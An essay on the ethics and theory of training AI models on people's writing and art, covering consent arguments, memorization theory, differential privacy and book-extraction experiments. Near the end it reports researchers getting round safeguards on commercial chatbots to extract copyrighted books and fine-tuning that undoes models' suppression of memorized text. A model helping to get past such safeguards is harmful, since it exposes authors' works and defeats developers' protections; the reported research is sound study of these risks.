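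Even this doesn't give the novelist a right to refuse. Artists answer for what they borrow, but they mostly don't ask permission to borrow it. If nobody can answer for what a model borrows, that might be a reason to require permission, but it might equally be a reason to make developers document their sources or label what their systems make. Permission wouldn't supply what Bozenhard finds missing, because even if the novelist agreed to the training, nobody would be better able to say what the model had taken from her. She could waive her own complaint, but the damage he fears is to creative life in general. The same problem would arise if a developer trained only on Homer, whose permission nobody needs. Bozenhard acknowledges that he has yet to work out what kind of property right could follow from his idea.

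### Stolen wheat

In *AI Art is Theft*, Trystan Goetze defends the artists' charge of theft, which Shoemaker rejected. One artist compared AI companies to people who send robots into a farmer's field to harvest the wheat without asking and deliver it to bakers. The bakers make good bread from it, but the farmer who grew the wheat still has rent to pay.

Goetze uses John Locke's account of property to support the comparison. On Locke's account, people own themselves and therefore their labour, so someone who mixes her labour with materials that anyone may use comes to own the result. A novelist does this with materials such as language, ideas, stories, techniques and works in the public domain. She therefore owns her novel as the farmer owns his wheat, and a developer who uses it to build a model without her permission is like a baker who uses stolen wheat.

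Unlike the farmer, who has lost his wheat, the novelist still has her novel. Goetze replies that theft need not deprive anyone of anything. Someone who steals an artist's style or labour leaves her with all her pictures. On this account, these are thefts because the thief uses, without the victim's consent, something she has a claim to.

That reply doesn't solve a harder problem raised by the list of free materials. If nobody can own techniques, ideas and ways of telling a story, the novelist doesn't own the ones in her book, and those are what a model acquires when it learns from the book without memorizing it. Goetze can say that the developer used the whole novel to acquire them, and that the novel belongs to the novelist. But a student of crime fiction also uses whole novels to learn these things. Goetze takes this objection, which Shoemaker also presses, more seriously than any other.

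Kreuder also starts from Locke, and reaches the stronger conclusion that people whose work went into the training data own part of what the model produces. To avoid implying that a teacher owns part of his students' essays, he argues that a model's output is wholly determined by its input, while human learners have a spontaneity that models, "at least currently", seem to lack. This contrast is a weak basis for a right. The training data alone doesn't determine the output, because training starts from random weights, many systems choose each word partly by chance, and the output also depends on the user's prompt. And even if psychologists proved that schooling and upbringing determined every sentence students write, the teacher still wouldn't own a share of their essays. Goetze declines to rely on a similar contrast because it would make human creativity depend on whether human choices are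 undetermined.

*The AI Copyright Trap* (2025) objects to this style of argument, calling it a fallacy to infer a property right from the fact that something has value. Labour also doesn't seem to explain why the private person minds the use of her posts about her illness. Each post may have taken her ten minutes to write, and she would mind just as much if it had taken five.

### What people thought they were permitting

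Goetze's own way of telling artists from developers has little to do with labour. It relies on what people expect when they share their work:

1. Showing work to the public permits the uses that people who share such work generally accept, and no others.
2. Artists accept that other artists will learn from what they post. Until recently, most had no idea that anyone was collecting it to train models.
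3. So posting the work did not permit training, and developers should have asked.

Goetze draws a comparison with social media, where people posted personal details to keep in touch with friends and the platforms used them to target advertisements. Goetze also borrows a point from the philosopher Kai Spiekermann and colleagues, that secretly copying someone's notes is wrong even if some good comes of it. Kreuder uses the same consideration to answer the claim that anyone who put work online tacitly consented. People who uploaded their work before they had heard of generative AI, he says, could hardly have agreed to that use, even tacitly.

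This argument fits the teacher's case better than the labour argument does, because he gave his students the essay to learn from.

The weak point is the phrase "and no others", because people often put published work to uses its author never imagined, and most of those uses wrong nobody. A novelist who published in 1950 did not foresee a linguist counting her adverbs by computer. Or suppose one of the teacher's students opens a chain of tutoring schools and teaches the method in the essay to thousands of paying customers. The teacher didn't expect this, but he couldn't have forbidden it.

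A defender can reply that the test is whether the new use defeats the reasons people had for sharing. Counting the adverbs in a novel doesn't defeat the novelist's reasons for publishing it. Search engines copied pages written before anyone had heard of a search engine, but they sent readers to those pages. By contrast, Pasquale, Malone and Ting note in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (2025) that an AI system can paraphrase a news story so that readers no longer need to visit the publisher's site. That defeats the purpose of someone who posted her writing to be found. As for the tutoring schools, everyone who teaches knows that pupils may become rivals.

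This reply makes the argument more plausible, but it still leaves a dispute about whether permission is required by default. Goetze, following Spiekermann, assumes that taking something from others needs permission unless a shared understanding already allows it. The legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Jessica Litman, whom Goetze answers, think sharing is the default online and that strict permission rules stifle creative work. Evidence of what artists expected in 2015 can show that they didn't waive any claim by posting their pictures, but it can't settle whether they had a claim in the first place.

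The argument is strongest for work published before people knew about AI training. *Don't train your model on my novel*, a 2025 study, found statements forbidding AI training on the copyright pages of a sizeable minority of recent novels, though they probably have no legal force. A novelist who prints no such statement today hasn't given permission, even if a developer might infer that they have accepted the risk. Someone who leaves a bicycle unlocked in a city full of thieves hasn't given it away. Staying on Instagram is also poor evidence that an artist has agreed to anything if all their customers are there.

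### Millions of works at once

Goetze also argues from speed and scale. Locke held that people who take from the common stock must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Goetze admits that training uses up no pictures, so this limit doesn't apply directly, but paid work does run short. A human imitator studies a few pictures at a time and paints slowly, while an image generator draws on as many as billions of pictures and makes new ones as fast as its owner can supply computing power. *Dream machine* (2026) similarly argues that no buyer, publisher or broadcaster has ever collected the work of so many people in a single operation.

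Goetze explains this injustice using John Rawls's view that inequalities in goods such as income and opportunity are fair only if they benefit those who have least. Image generators take income from artists, many of whom are already badly paid, and the gains go to some of the richest companies in the world.

It is doubtful that the threat to writers' livelihoods gives any individual a right to refuse to let others learn from their work. A student who never slept, had read everything his teacher and the teacher's colleagues had written, and sold essays on demand for pennies would put many of them out of work. Many people would want the state to help those who lost their work or to limit what the student could sell, but few would say that he had needed the teacher's permission to read.

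Goetze accepts that royalties would not end the injustice, because image generators would still crowd artists out. Consent would not end it either, for the same reason. If a developer trained a model only on pictures from photographers and illustrators who were glad to sell, those who never signed would still lose the same commissions to it. One illustrator's refusal would hardly protect her, since the model could learn to draw dragons from other people's pictures of dragons.

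One of Goetze's replies does concern consent. Rawls held that a society must distribute the social basis of self-respect fairly, along with other goods. When companies ignore the wishes of an entire profession, its members can reasonably conclude that their wishes don't count, and asking them would help even if it saved no jobs. Refusal could also give them bargaining power. One refusal does a developer no harm, but if thousands of illustrators could all refuse, they could bargain together as a union does. On this reading, scale supports a right that people use collectively, whose value to each of them depends on how many others use it.

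### A licence for machines to learn

The "learnright" would write some of these complaints into law. MIT Sloan traces the idea to Thomas Malone, a management professor there, who proposed it in 2023, and Pasquale and colleagues have since developed it. Copyright holders would gain an exclusive right to license their work for AI training, alongside their existing rights. People could still learn from the works for free, because the argument for the new right is that AI systems process information far faster and more cheaply than people can. In *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era*, Malone also invokes unjust enrichment, the principle that someone who gains unfairly at another's expense must compensate that person, even without a contract.

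Supporters of requiring permission can point to earlier technologies. *Dream machine* presents "don't train without consent" as the latest in a series of demands that creators have made about printing, broadcasting, sampling and streaming. But the earlier demands all concerned people who passed on the work, or a recognizable piece of it, to an audience. Training need not involve this, so covering it requires a new right.

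The Foundation for American Innovation's *Promote the Progress* (2025) argues that copyright has nothing to do with learning, "by brains or machines", and that the law should regulate a model's outputs, not its inputs. A supporter of the learnright can accept this description of copyright and still ask lawmakers for a new right. Objections about consequences are more worrying. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, fears that a few large companies would control the supply of training data. It cites Ross Intelligence, a start-up that tried to license training material from the legal publisher it hoped to compete with. Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025), another version of the EFF article, repeats the writer Cory Doctorow's remark that giving new rights to creators who face powerful publishers is like giving extra lunch money to a bullied child. An obscure novelist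 might have to sign over her learnright to get published.

These consequences count against a law, but she could have a moral claim even if no good law protected it. Her difficulty is that the reasons behind the learnright are mostly about money. Unjust enrichment calls for repayment, which doesn't require a veto. The economist Joshua Gans has proposed dropping the veto. Under his plan, as described in *Involuntary Credit* (Brinsa, 2026), companies could train on anything without asking, and creators whose losses passed a threshold could later claim the profits they would have earned if the AI had never existed, minus what they did earn. Brinsa objects that a novelist would have to pay experts to prove her loss before she recovered any of it.

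That objection gives a practical reason for a veto, since a developer that needs her licence has to approach her first and can't leave her to seek payment afterwards. But it supports refusal only as a way of getting paid, and the private person doesn't want to be paid for the posts about her illness. If she holds the copyright in them, a learnright would let her refuse, although none of the reasons for creating it were about people like her.

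### Whether the model has to reproduce anything

None of these arguments depends on the model reproducing anyone's work. The gallery argument comes closest to being about copying, but it concerns the copy the crawler makes. A developer that deleted the pages without training on them would still have broken the owner's rule. The freedom-of-thought argument and the argument from expectation are objections to the training itself, whatever the model retains. Bozenhard's moral complaint is clearest in cases of plagiarism, but he extends it to learning that leads to no output.

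Goetze considered basing the charge of theft on copying but decided against it, because image generators copy too rarely for that to be the central complaint. Goetze thinks the argument from broken expectations, if it works at all, may extend to some machine-learning systems that don't generate anything.

According to the argument from scale, developers don't answer an illustrator's complaint by saying that their model only learned from her pictures, because that learning is what allows the model to take her commissions. A model that could only reproduce its training pictures would be little threat to her, since a customer who wants a new picture can't use an old one, but a model that has learned well can draw what the customer asks for. American judges have discussed the same kind of harm under the name of market dilution.

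According to the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Westkamp on The Freedom to Mine and Train AI Models* (2026), the lawyer Guido Westkamp thinks that how long copies last during training reveals little about the interests at stake, which are whether outputs can replace a person's work and whether they bear on her personality. The arguments for permission therefore give a famous novelist and an obscure one much the same claim, if they give them one at all. The famous novelist can add that the model recites her book, and she is better placed to bargain with whoever publishes the model.

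## Theory: whether a system can learn from people without memorizing them

The defence of training assumes that a model can learn from people's data without memorizing it. The model would learn what the private person's posts have in common with thousands of others and keep nothing unique to her. Computer scientists have tried to define this condition precisely enough to prove theorems about it, and have asked whether a system that meets it can still work well.

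### Why a good learner memorizes rare cases

Modern image and text classifiers typically get 95 to 100% of their training examples right, even when they get only 50 to 80% of new ones right, so they must be memorizing a good deal. This is surprising on the traditional view, which holds that a program that fits every oddity in its training data, mistakes included, should do worse on new cases than one that sticks to broad patterns. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Vitaly Feldman (2019) explained it by arguing that real data often has a long tail, meaning a great many kinds of case that each turn up very rarely. With such data, a learner has to fit some single examples to get its error as low as possible.

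Suppose a program reads 1,000 forum posts about symptoms, each labeled with the illness the writer turned out to have, and must then name the illness behind new posts. In 900 of the posts, the symptoms match those in at least one other post. Each of the remaining 100 describes a pattern that occurs only once in the collection, and none of the other posts helps to diagnose it. Fifty of these patterns are uncommon, and each will appear in one of every 1,000 new posts. The other fifty are far rarer, and each will appear in one new post in a million.

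If the program ignores all 100, it will misdiagnose about 5% of new posts, all of which it could have got right (50 × 0.1%, plus a negligible amount for the freak cases). It can't memorize only the fifty useful posts, because it has seen each pattern only once and can't tell the uncommon ones from the freakish ones. If it memorized fifty of the 100 at random, it would still misdiagnose about 2.5%. To avoid all these errors, it has to memorize all 100, including the fifty freakish ones, which together improve its accuracy by only 0.005%.

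Feldman's theorem puts this arithmetic in general form. For examples that occur once, it says that

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples that the learner doesn't fit),

where τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind of case, given that it has turned up exactly once. In the invented example τ₁ is about 0.05%, halfway between 0.1% and almost nothing, and 100 × 0.05% gives the same 5%. Feldman also works out a larger case, with 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples then occur only once. A learner that fits none of them makes errors on about 7% more cases than it needs to, when the lowest possible error is about 15%. Without a long tail, τ₁ is close to zero and forgetting costs almost nothing.

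Feldman counts an example as memorized when the learner gets it right much more often if the example was in the training data than if it wasn't:

mem = Pr[right, with the example in training] − Pr[right, without it].

If the program diagnoses a post about flu correctly 97% of the time with that post in its training data and 96% of the time without it, the post's score is 0.01. For a post by the only person in the collection with some rare disease, the figures might be 95% and 2%, which gives a score of 0.93.

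The program here stores a label, and perhaps not a word of the post, so the theorem doesn't show that a good language model must be able to recite the obscure novelist's book. Feldman mentions later work proving that, for some natural kinds of data, the best learners must keep information about the whole example. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets. Feldman and a colleague, Chiyuan Zhang, tested the original idea on standard image collections. The examples their classifiers memorized were a mixture of mislabelled pictures, outliers and correctly labelled but unusual ones, and accuracy fell significantly when the researchers removed these examples from the training data.

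A good learner is therefore most likely to memorize people whose data is unusual. If a woman in the collection has flu, hundreds of others have described the same thing, and the program would perform about as well without her data. But if she has a disease that nobody else in the collection has, the program performs better by memorizing her case. Developers can truthfully tell most people that their data makes almost no difference, but they can't tell her that, and she probably has more to fear from exposure than someone with flu.

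Preventing memorization can also harm people like her. Feldman uses the theory to explain experiments in which limits on memorization reduced accuracy most for the groups with the least data. A program that kept nothing of her post would protect her but could misdiagnose the next person with the same disease. The developer therefore has a good reason to want her post in the training data, and also a reason to ask for her consent, because nobody else can provide the same information.

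### A limit on what one record can change

Statistics about thousands of people can expose one of them. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of a medical database that answers only questions about large groups. Someone asks how many people have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Subtracting the second answer from the first shows whether Mr X has the trait. So limiting a system to general patterns doesn't by itself protect anyone.

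One remedy is to add a little randomness to each answer, so that nobody can tell whether the count included Mr X. Differential privacy makes this precise. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set of outcomes S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Under ε-differential privacy, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome of a procedure by at most a factor of e^ε. The procedure can be training a model, and the outcome can be anything the model might later do, such as revealing a person's illness.

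The strength of the guarantee depends on ε. Suppose a model trained without her post would have a one-in-a-million chance of revealing her illness by a lucky guess. At ε = 0.1, including the post multiplies that chance by at most about 1.11. At ε = 8, it could multiply the chance by as much as 2,981, to about one in 335. These are upper limits, and the real risk may be far smaller. Unlike a filter on outputs, the guarantee holds whatever anyone does with the finished model.

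Protection weakens for someone who appears more than once. If she wrote ten posts, removing each one can change the probability by a factor of up to 1.11, so removing all ten can change it by a factor of up to e^1, or about 2.72. For 500 posts the limit is e^50, a number with 22 digits, and the guarantee is worthless. The famous novelist has the same problem if thousands of copies of her book are online. Feldman's score similarly misses memorization of a much-copied book. Deleting one copy changes almost nothing, so each copy scores close to zero even if the model can recite the book.

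A developer can instead count everything one person wrote as a single record. It then has to know which posts are hers, and it usually has to add more noise, which makes the model less accurate. She learns little from a promise of differential privacy until she knows both ε and what the developer counts as a record.

A strict guarantee also rules out the memorizing that Feldman's learner needs. If the program would diagnose the rare disease correctly 2% of the time without the post, then at ε = 0.1 adding the post can raise that to at most 2.2%. At ε = 8, the formula allows complete memorization of the post. Feldman cites experiments from 2017 in which differentially private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on a harder set of digits. A developer who advertises both excellent performance on rare cases and strong protection for the people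 who supplied them is probably overstating one of them.

### The smoker's premiums

Dwork and Roth describe differential privacy as a promise from whoever holds the data: "You will not be affected, adversely or otherwise, by allowing your data" to be used in a study. Their example is a smoker whose insurer knows that he smokes. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurer raises his premiums. He is worse off, unless the news persuades him to quit. But Dwork and Roth hold that the study did not leak his information, because his premiums would have risen even if he had not taken part.

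*Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) gives a more striking example. In 1954, researchers first published statistics linking cigarettes to lung cancer deaths. A millennial who smokes today may pay more for insurance because of that finding, although he wasn't alive when they collected the data.

This is the clearest formal statement of the idea that learning about a population doesn't violate the individuals in it. Unlike the parity argument, it doesn't depend on a likeness between machines and students. Under its test, a system has learned only about the population if the result would have been almost the same without your data. It also explains why a right to refuse would not have helped the smoker financially.

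The smoker may still feel that someone now knows too much about him. *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010) describes a classifier that learns from differentially private data and predicts private facts about individuals, with similar accuracy for people inside and outside the dataset. Someone who wants to know a person's secret doesn't care whether that person contributed to the study. Dwork and Roth can accept this and say that the complaint is about what people do with a finding. The smoker could reasonably want a law against charging smokers more, whether or not he had been in the study.

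The case doesn't show that nobody needed to ask the smoker, because harm isn't the only thing that can give him a claim. The hospital patients in O'Neil's example had a claim against injections that the researchers thought carried no serious risk. Differential privacy also limits only what a study's results reveal, not what data the study uses. Someone still had to collect the smoker's records and read them into a computer, and a developer that trained with perfect differential privacy would still have a stored copy of the private person's posts, which thieves could steal.

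The promise also makes most sense when the holder of the data gives it to someone who is free to decline. For example, *Differential Privacy* (2014), a paper on choosing ε by economic reasoning, works out how much to pay participants in a study who fear that their insurers will learn that they smoke, which would cost them an average of $1,274 in premiums. Suppose that an insurer has a 5% chance of finding out even if a smoker doesn't join. His expected loss is then about $64, and joining at ε = 0.1 raises it by at most 10.5%, or about $7. An offer of $20 gives him a good reason to join, but the calculation puts a price on his agreement and assumes that the researchers will ask for it.

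*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) accepts that a finding which generalizes to people outside the data doesn't breach anyone's confidentiality, and leaves policymakers to decide whether to permit such inferences.

The study would have reached the same finding without any one smoker, but if all the smokers had refused, there would have been no finding. The formula's limit also weakens as the group grows. For 10,000 people at ε = 0.1, the factor is e^1000, which is effectively no limit, and it has to be that loose or the study could learn nothing about smokers. Similarly, a single vote almost never decides an election, but nobody infers that a government may skip the voting. "Your data made no difference" is a good answer to someone who fears that taking part will expose her, but a poor reason for not asking millions of people, if they had a claim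 to be asked.

A developer can rely on the smoker's case only if its model would have been nearly the same without a person's data. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, and only an experiment can show whether it is true for a given person.

### Staying close to a model that never saw the book

Differential privacy limits every kind of influence, which is more than many authors would ask for. The obscure novelist may not mind if a model picks up something from her plots, so long as it doesn't print her pages. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, propose a condition aimed at the pages, which they call near access-freeness. It compares a model p with a "safe" model that had no access to a protected work C. The model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every output y and every protected work C,

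p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x).

At k = 10, p may be up to 1,024 times as likely as the safe model to write out a page of the novel. That is still very unlikely, because a model that never saw the novel has only a minuscule chance of producing the page by luck.

One way to build such a model is to split the training data in two, so that each book is in only one half, train a model on each half, and combine the two models. Vyas and colleagues work through a simple case in which each model recites its own book half the time and otherwise writes ordinary text, with the same probabilities as the other model. The combined model starts with the lower of the two models' probabilities for each possible output. Each book gets zero, because one of the models never writes it. The ordinary text that remains has a total probability of one half, and doubling every probability brings the total to 1. The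 combined model therefore never recites either book, and no output is more than twice as likely as it was under either of the original models, so k is 1.

Near access-freeness concerns only outputs. Vyas and colleagues note that a model could encode its whole training set in its weights, which differential privacy would never allow, and still not violate copyright if it never output anything similar to that data. This is close to the repaired parity argument, if that argument is read as saying that the wrong lies in replaying a work and not in storing it. Vyas and colleagues set aside whether copying books for training is itself lawful.

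In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Aloni Cohen (2025) proved that the condition doesn't reliably prevent replaying either. One counterexample uses the method of taking the lower probability, with a training procedure whose models return a book when a user describes its ideas. A user asks for advice in rhyme about proceeding in life and weathering fear and loneliness. The model trained on Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* returns the book with certainty, while the other model spreads its probability over countless texts and gives the book a tiny share. The lower of the two probabilities is zero for every text except the book, so after rescaling the combined model outputs the book every time. The guarantee still holds, but only with a k so large for that prompt that it doesn't limit copying.

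In Cohen's other counterexample, k stays small for every prompt, but each answer leaks a little of the training data, so a user who asks enough questions can reconstruct all of it. Both models are contrived, and Cohen acknowledges that near access-freeness may give useful protection in many natural settings.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) combines a strong model, trained on unchecked text, with a safe one trained only on permissively licensed text, and sets a budget of K bits for how far a whole answer may depart from the safe model. The budget is useful only if it is small compared with how unlikely the safe model is to write a given passage. If the safe model would write a paragraph with probability 2^−150, a budget of 50 bits keeps the combined system's probability below 2^−100. A budget of 200 bits sets a limit of 2^50, which rules out nothing because no probability exceeds 1. *What Does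 a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) cites work by Segal and colleagues, who found that guarantees of this kind can be numerically uninformative and who extracted text from models that had them.

The same paper proposes that the safe model write several complete drafts and that some other rule choose among them. With 64 drafts, no passage can become more than 64 times as likely as in a single draft, an increase of at most 6 bits, whatever the rule is. The rule could even be a model trained on every novel in print, including the obscure novelist's. Her sentences could reach a user only by chance, but her book would have helped choose the draft. This system infringes her claim if it is against anyone learning from her book without permission, but almost certainly doesn't if it is only against copying.

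### Whether copyright can be reduced to privacy

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, object to the whole approach. Differential privacy and near access-freeness both ask how different the result would have been without a given work, and so treat influence as something to limit. But copyright law allows a great deal of influence. Anyone may use ideas, facts and old works, and people may sometimes take protected expression. The rap group 2 Live Crew borrowed heavily from Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", and the US Supreme Court sided with the group because its song was a parody. A model limited to writing what would have been likely without Orbison's song could hardly have written the parody.

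The formulas can also be too lenient. The photographer Lynn Goldsmith authorized Andy Warhol to make one illustration from her portrait of the singer Prince, and he made sixteen works from it. If a developer trained an image model on Warhol's versions but not on the photograph, an output might infringe Goldsmith's copyright, because her composition survives in Warhol's pictures. The formulas would still allow that output, because deleting her photograph from the training data would change nothing.

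The objection shows that the defence of training uses "learning" in two senses. In the smoker's sense, a system has merely learned if no one person's data mattered much. In the sense that applies to students, a writer may owe nearly everything to one novelist and still have merely learned from her, provided that he copies nothing. A system can learn in either sense without learning in the other. A model can recite a book that appears thousands of times in its data even though no single copy mattered, and a model can take most of its style from one author without repeating any of her lines. A developer that says its model picks up general patterns from millions of works is claiming the first kind of learning, while one that says its model learns as students do is claiming the second, and evidence for one claim isn't evidence for the other.

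Cohen agrees that copyright can't be reduced to privacy, but calls the suggestion that anyone is trying to do so a "straw man". The aim is a condition strong enough to prevent infringement. It may be too strict, since that only blocks some lawful outputs, but it mustn't be too lenient. Cohen therefore requires a "golden" dataset, in which at most one item derives from any protected work. The developer could keep only one image from among Goldsmith's photograph and Warhol's sixteen versions of it.

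Cohen then asks what a careful user should be able to rely on. The model is the clean room, a practice in reverse engineering where a team builds a compatible product from a description of the original without ever seeing it. Let β be the largest chance that a user would produce something very like a protected work, even if the developer had trained the model without that work. If the developer trains with differential privacy on a golden dataset, then the user's chance of copying any protected work with the real model is at most

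(e^ε N + 1) β + N δ,

where N is the number of protected works that the dataset draws on and δ is a small allowance for cases in which the privacy guarantee fails. With ε = 1, 10,000 works, δ = 0 and a β of one in a billion, the chance is at most about one in 37,000.

The limit grows with the number of works, so it is most useful for small collections. Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that one large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch is "hopeless". Users also can't check their own β. Cohen admits having no good argument that people can avoid echoing works they know well, except that we seem to avoid it every day.

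This guarantee protects the user who fears a lawsuit. Cohen suggests that the model's provider should pay for an infringing output if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Under that rule, the famous novelist, whose book is all over the web, could expect the provider to pay. If the obscure novelist's book appeared once and the model reproduced it anyway, the provider would owe nothing, and she would have to pursue whoever published the copy. Neither would have had a say in the training, because a golden dataset may include an unlicensed protected book as long as it appears only once.

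## Extraction experiments: how much text models repeat, and whose

No theorem can show whether a particular model has memorized an obscure novelist's book, but researchers can test this roughly by giving the model part of the text and measuring how readily it supplies the rest. They have now tested whole books this way, and the results vary enormously between books.

### How likely a model is to continue a passage

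Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, take 100 consecutive tokens from a book, give the model the first 50, and compute the extraction probability, which is the chance that it continues with exactly the other 50. (Cooper is the computer scientist who wrote with Grimmelmann, and Lemley is a law professor.) The formula is:

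p = P(x₅₁ | x₁ … x₅₀) × P(x₅₂ | x₁ … x₅₁) × … × P(x₁₀₀ | x₁ … x₉₉).

Each factor is the probability the model gives to the book's next token after everything before it. Anyone with the model's weights can calculate the product without generating thousands of continuations and counting the matches.

A model that gave every correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90% would produce the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time, because 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005. At 50% per token, the chance falls to about one in a quadrillion. But when the researchers gave Llama 1 30B, a model from Meta, the opening of a passage in *The Great Gatsby*, the probability of an exact 50-token continuation was about 35%, which requires an average of about 98% per token. Knowing English, or even Fitzgerald's style, doesn't make prose that predictable, so the result is strong evidence that the weights store the passage.

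The researchers checked this reasoning on text the models could not have memorized. They ran the same calculation on novels published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting training data for the Llama models being tested. In one of them, Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no passage reached a probability of one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model trained without whole copyrighted books, on *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. It could continue only famous quotations in the book, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama. The researchers count a passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, far above anything new prose reached.

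### Harry Potter and Sandman Slim

The newest version of the study covers 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. An earlier version covered 50 books and 17 models. All the books come from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers picked 100 books at random and chose the other 100 deliberately, including popular and obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. They tested a new passage about every ten characters through each book, which gave about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

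The table compares the first Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. It gives the share of each book that lies in passages with an extraction probability of at least 1% or at least 50%.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
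| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

The researchers also got Llama 3.1 70B to write out the entire Harry Potter book almost word for word, starting from its first few words. Few books come close to this. For most of the 200, less than 2% of the text could be extracted from the model, though for many the share was above 10%.

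The exceptions include Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, which was in the random half of the sample rather than among the books the researchers chose for their fame. About 49% of it was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, compared with about 4% and 6% from two models of similar size from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Averages hide these differences, so an author can learn almost nothing from them about her own book. Llama 3.1 70B has memorized only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. A developer could truthfully say that its model memorizes less than 1% of the text of the books it trained on, even though the same model contains nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*.

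Models memorize more of popular books partly because the training data contains more copies of them. Reviewers quote them, fans post excerpts and pirates upload whole copies. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested, from several companies, had all memorized the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain famous lines that many websites repeat. Developers' choices also affect how much a model memorizes. Meta trained every Llama model on Books3, but the newer versions have generally memorized more of particular books than older versions of similar size. These findings are consistent with Feldman's argument that a good learner must fit rare cases, since a model can memorize one item because it is unusual and another because it appears often.

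### Four commercial systems

Open-weight models like these continue whatever text they receive, but most people use chatbots, which refuse some requests and filter their output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025. Counting only nearly exact stretches of at least 100 words, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They first had to get round safeguards on two of the four systems.

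The researchers tried thirteen books published before 2020, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Claude produced nearly all of the Harry Potter book, *1984*, and two books whose copyright has expired. None of the four systems produced any of *The Duchess War*, a novel from 2012. But a small percentage can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* from Grok 3 came to about 3,700.

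Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each of the four companies' systems, and they warn that their results don't show which one memorizes most. They also mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized, so their sample leans towards books that are easy to recover. Their results do establish that a commercial product could hold and release whole copyrighted books even with its safeguards in place.

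### Text that a model holds but does not show

A model may have memorized a book even if it doesn't repeat it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. When they asked GPT-4o for text matching scenes from these books, it never repeated more than 26 words in a row. After further training, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, including runs of more than 460 words. The further training didn't include the tested books, so the text must already have been in the models' weights.

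Llama 3.1 405B shows this most clearly because Meta published it both before and after training it to be an assistant. On the researchers' measure, the original version reproduced up to 92% of a book. The assistant version reproduced between 10.5% and 24.5% of the books they tested, and further training raised this to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The assistant training had made the model much less likely to output the books but had not removed them.

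The headline percentages somewhat overstate how much text the models reproduced, because Liu and colleagues count every run of five or more matching words, and short runs often match by chance. When they compared what a model had written for one book with an unrelated book, about 11% of the unrelated book counted as reproduced. The average after further training was 35% in one main experiment and 49% in the other. In both, more than three quarters of the matched words were in runs of only five to nine words.

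Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, criticize this use of short matches and name Liu and colleagues among those who rely on it. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, on Wikipedia articles from that data and on others written later. With ten-token continuations, about seven or eight words, the model matched 7.5% of the articles it had trained on. But about 1.8% of the later articles would also match, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was text the model could predict without having trained on it. With 50-token continuations, the model matched 0.74% of the articles it had trained on and almost none of the later ones.

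This criticism weakens the averages more than the conclusion. Matching runs of at least 50 words in GPT-4o's output covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, and predictability can't explain that. The experiment shows that some books remain in the weights of models that don't normally reproduce them, but probably fewer books, and less of each, than the averages suggest.

Cooper and colleagues then measured how much of a book a model has memorized, including text that no one could practically extract. For Llama 3.1 70B, they compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a novel that Dan Brown published after the model's training data ended. They removed the later novel's quotations from older texts and used the probability of its most predictable remaining passage as a threshold. Passages of *The Da Vinci Code* above that threshold are more probable than the model's general knowledge of Brown's prose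 would explain. The researchers found 68.5% of the book above the threshold, but only 12.3% could be extracted word for word within 100,000 tries.

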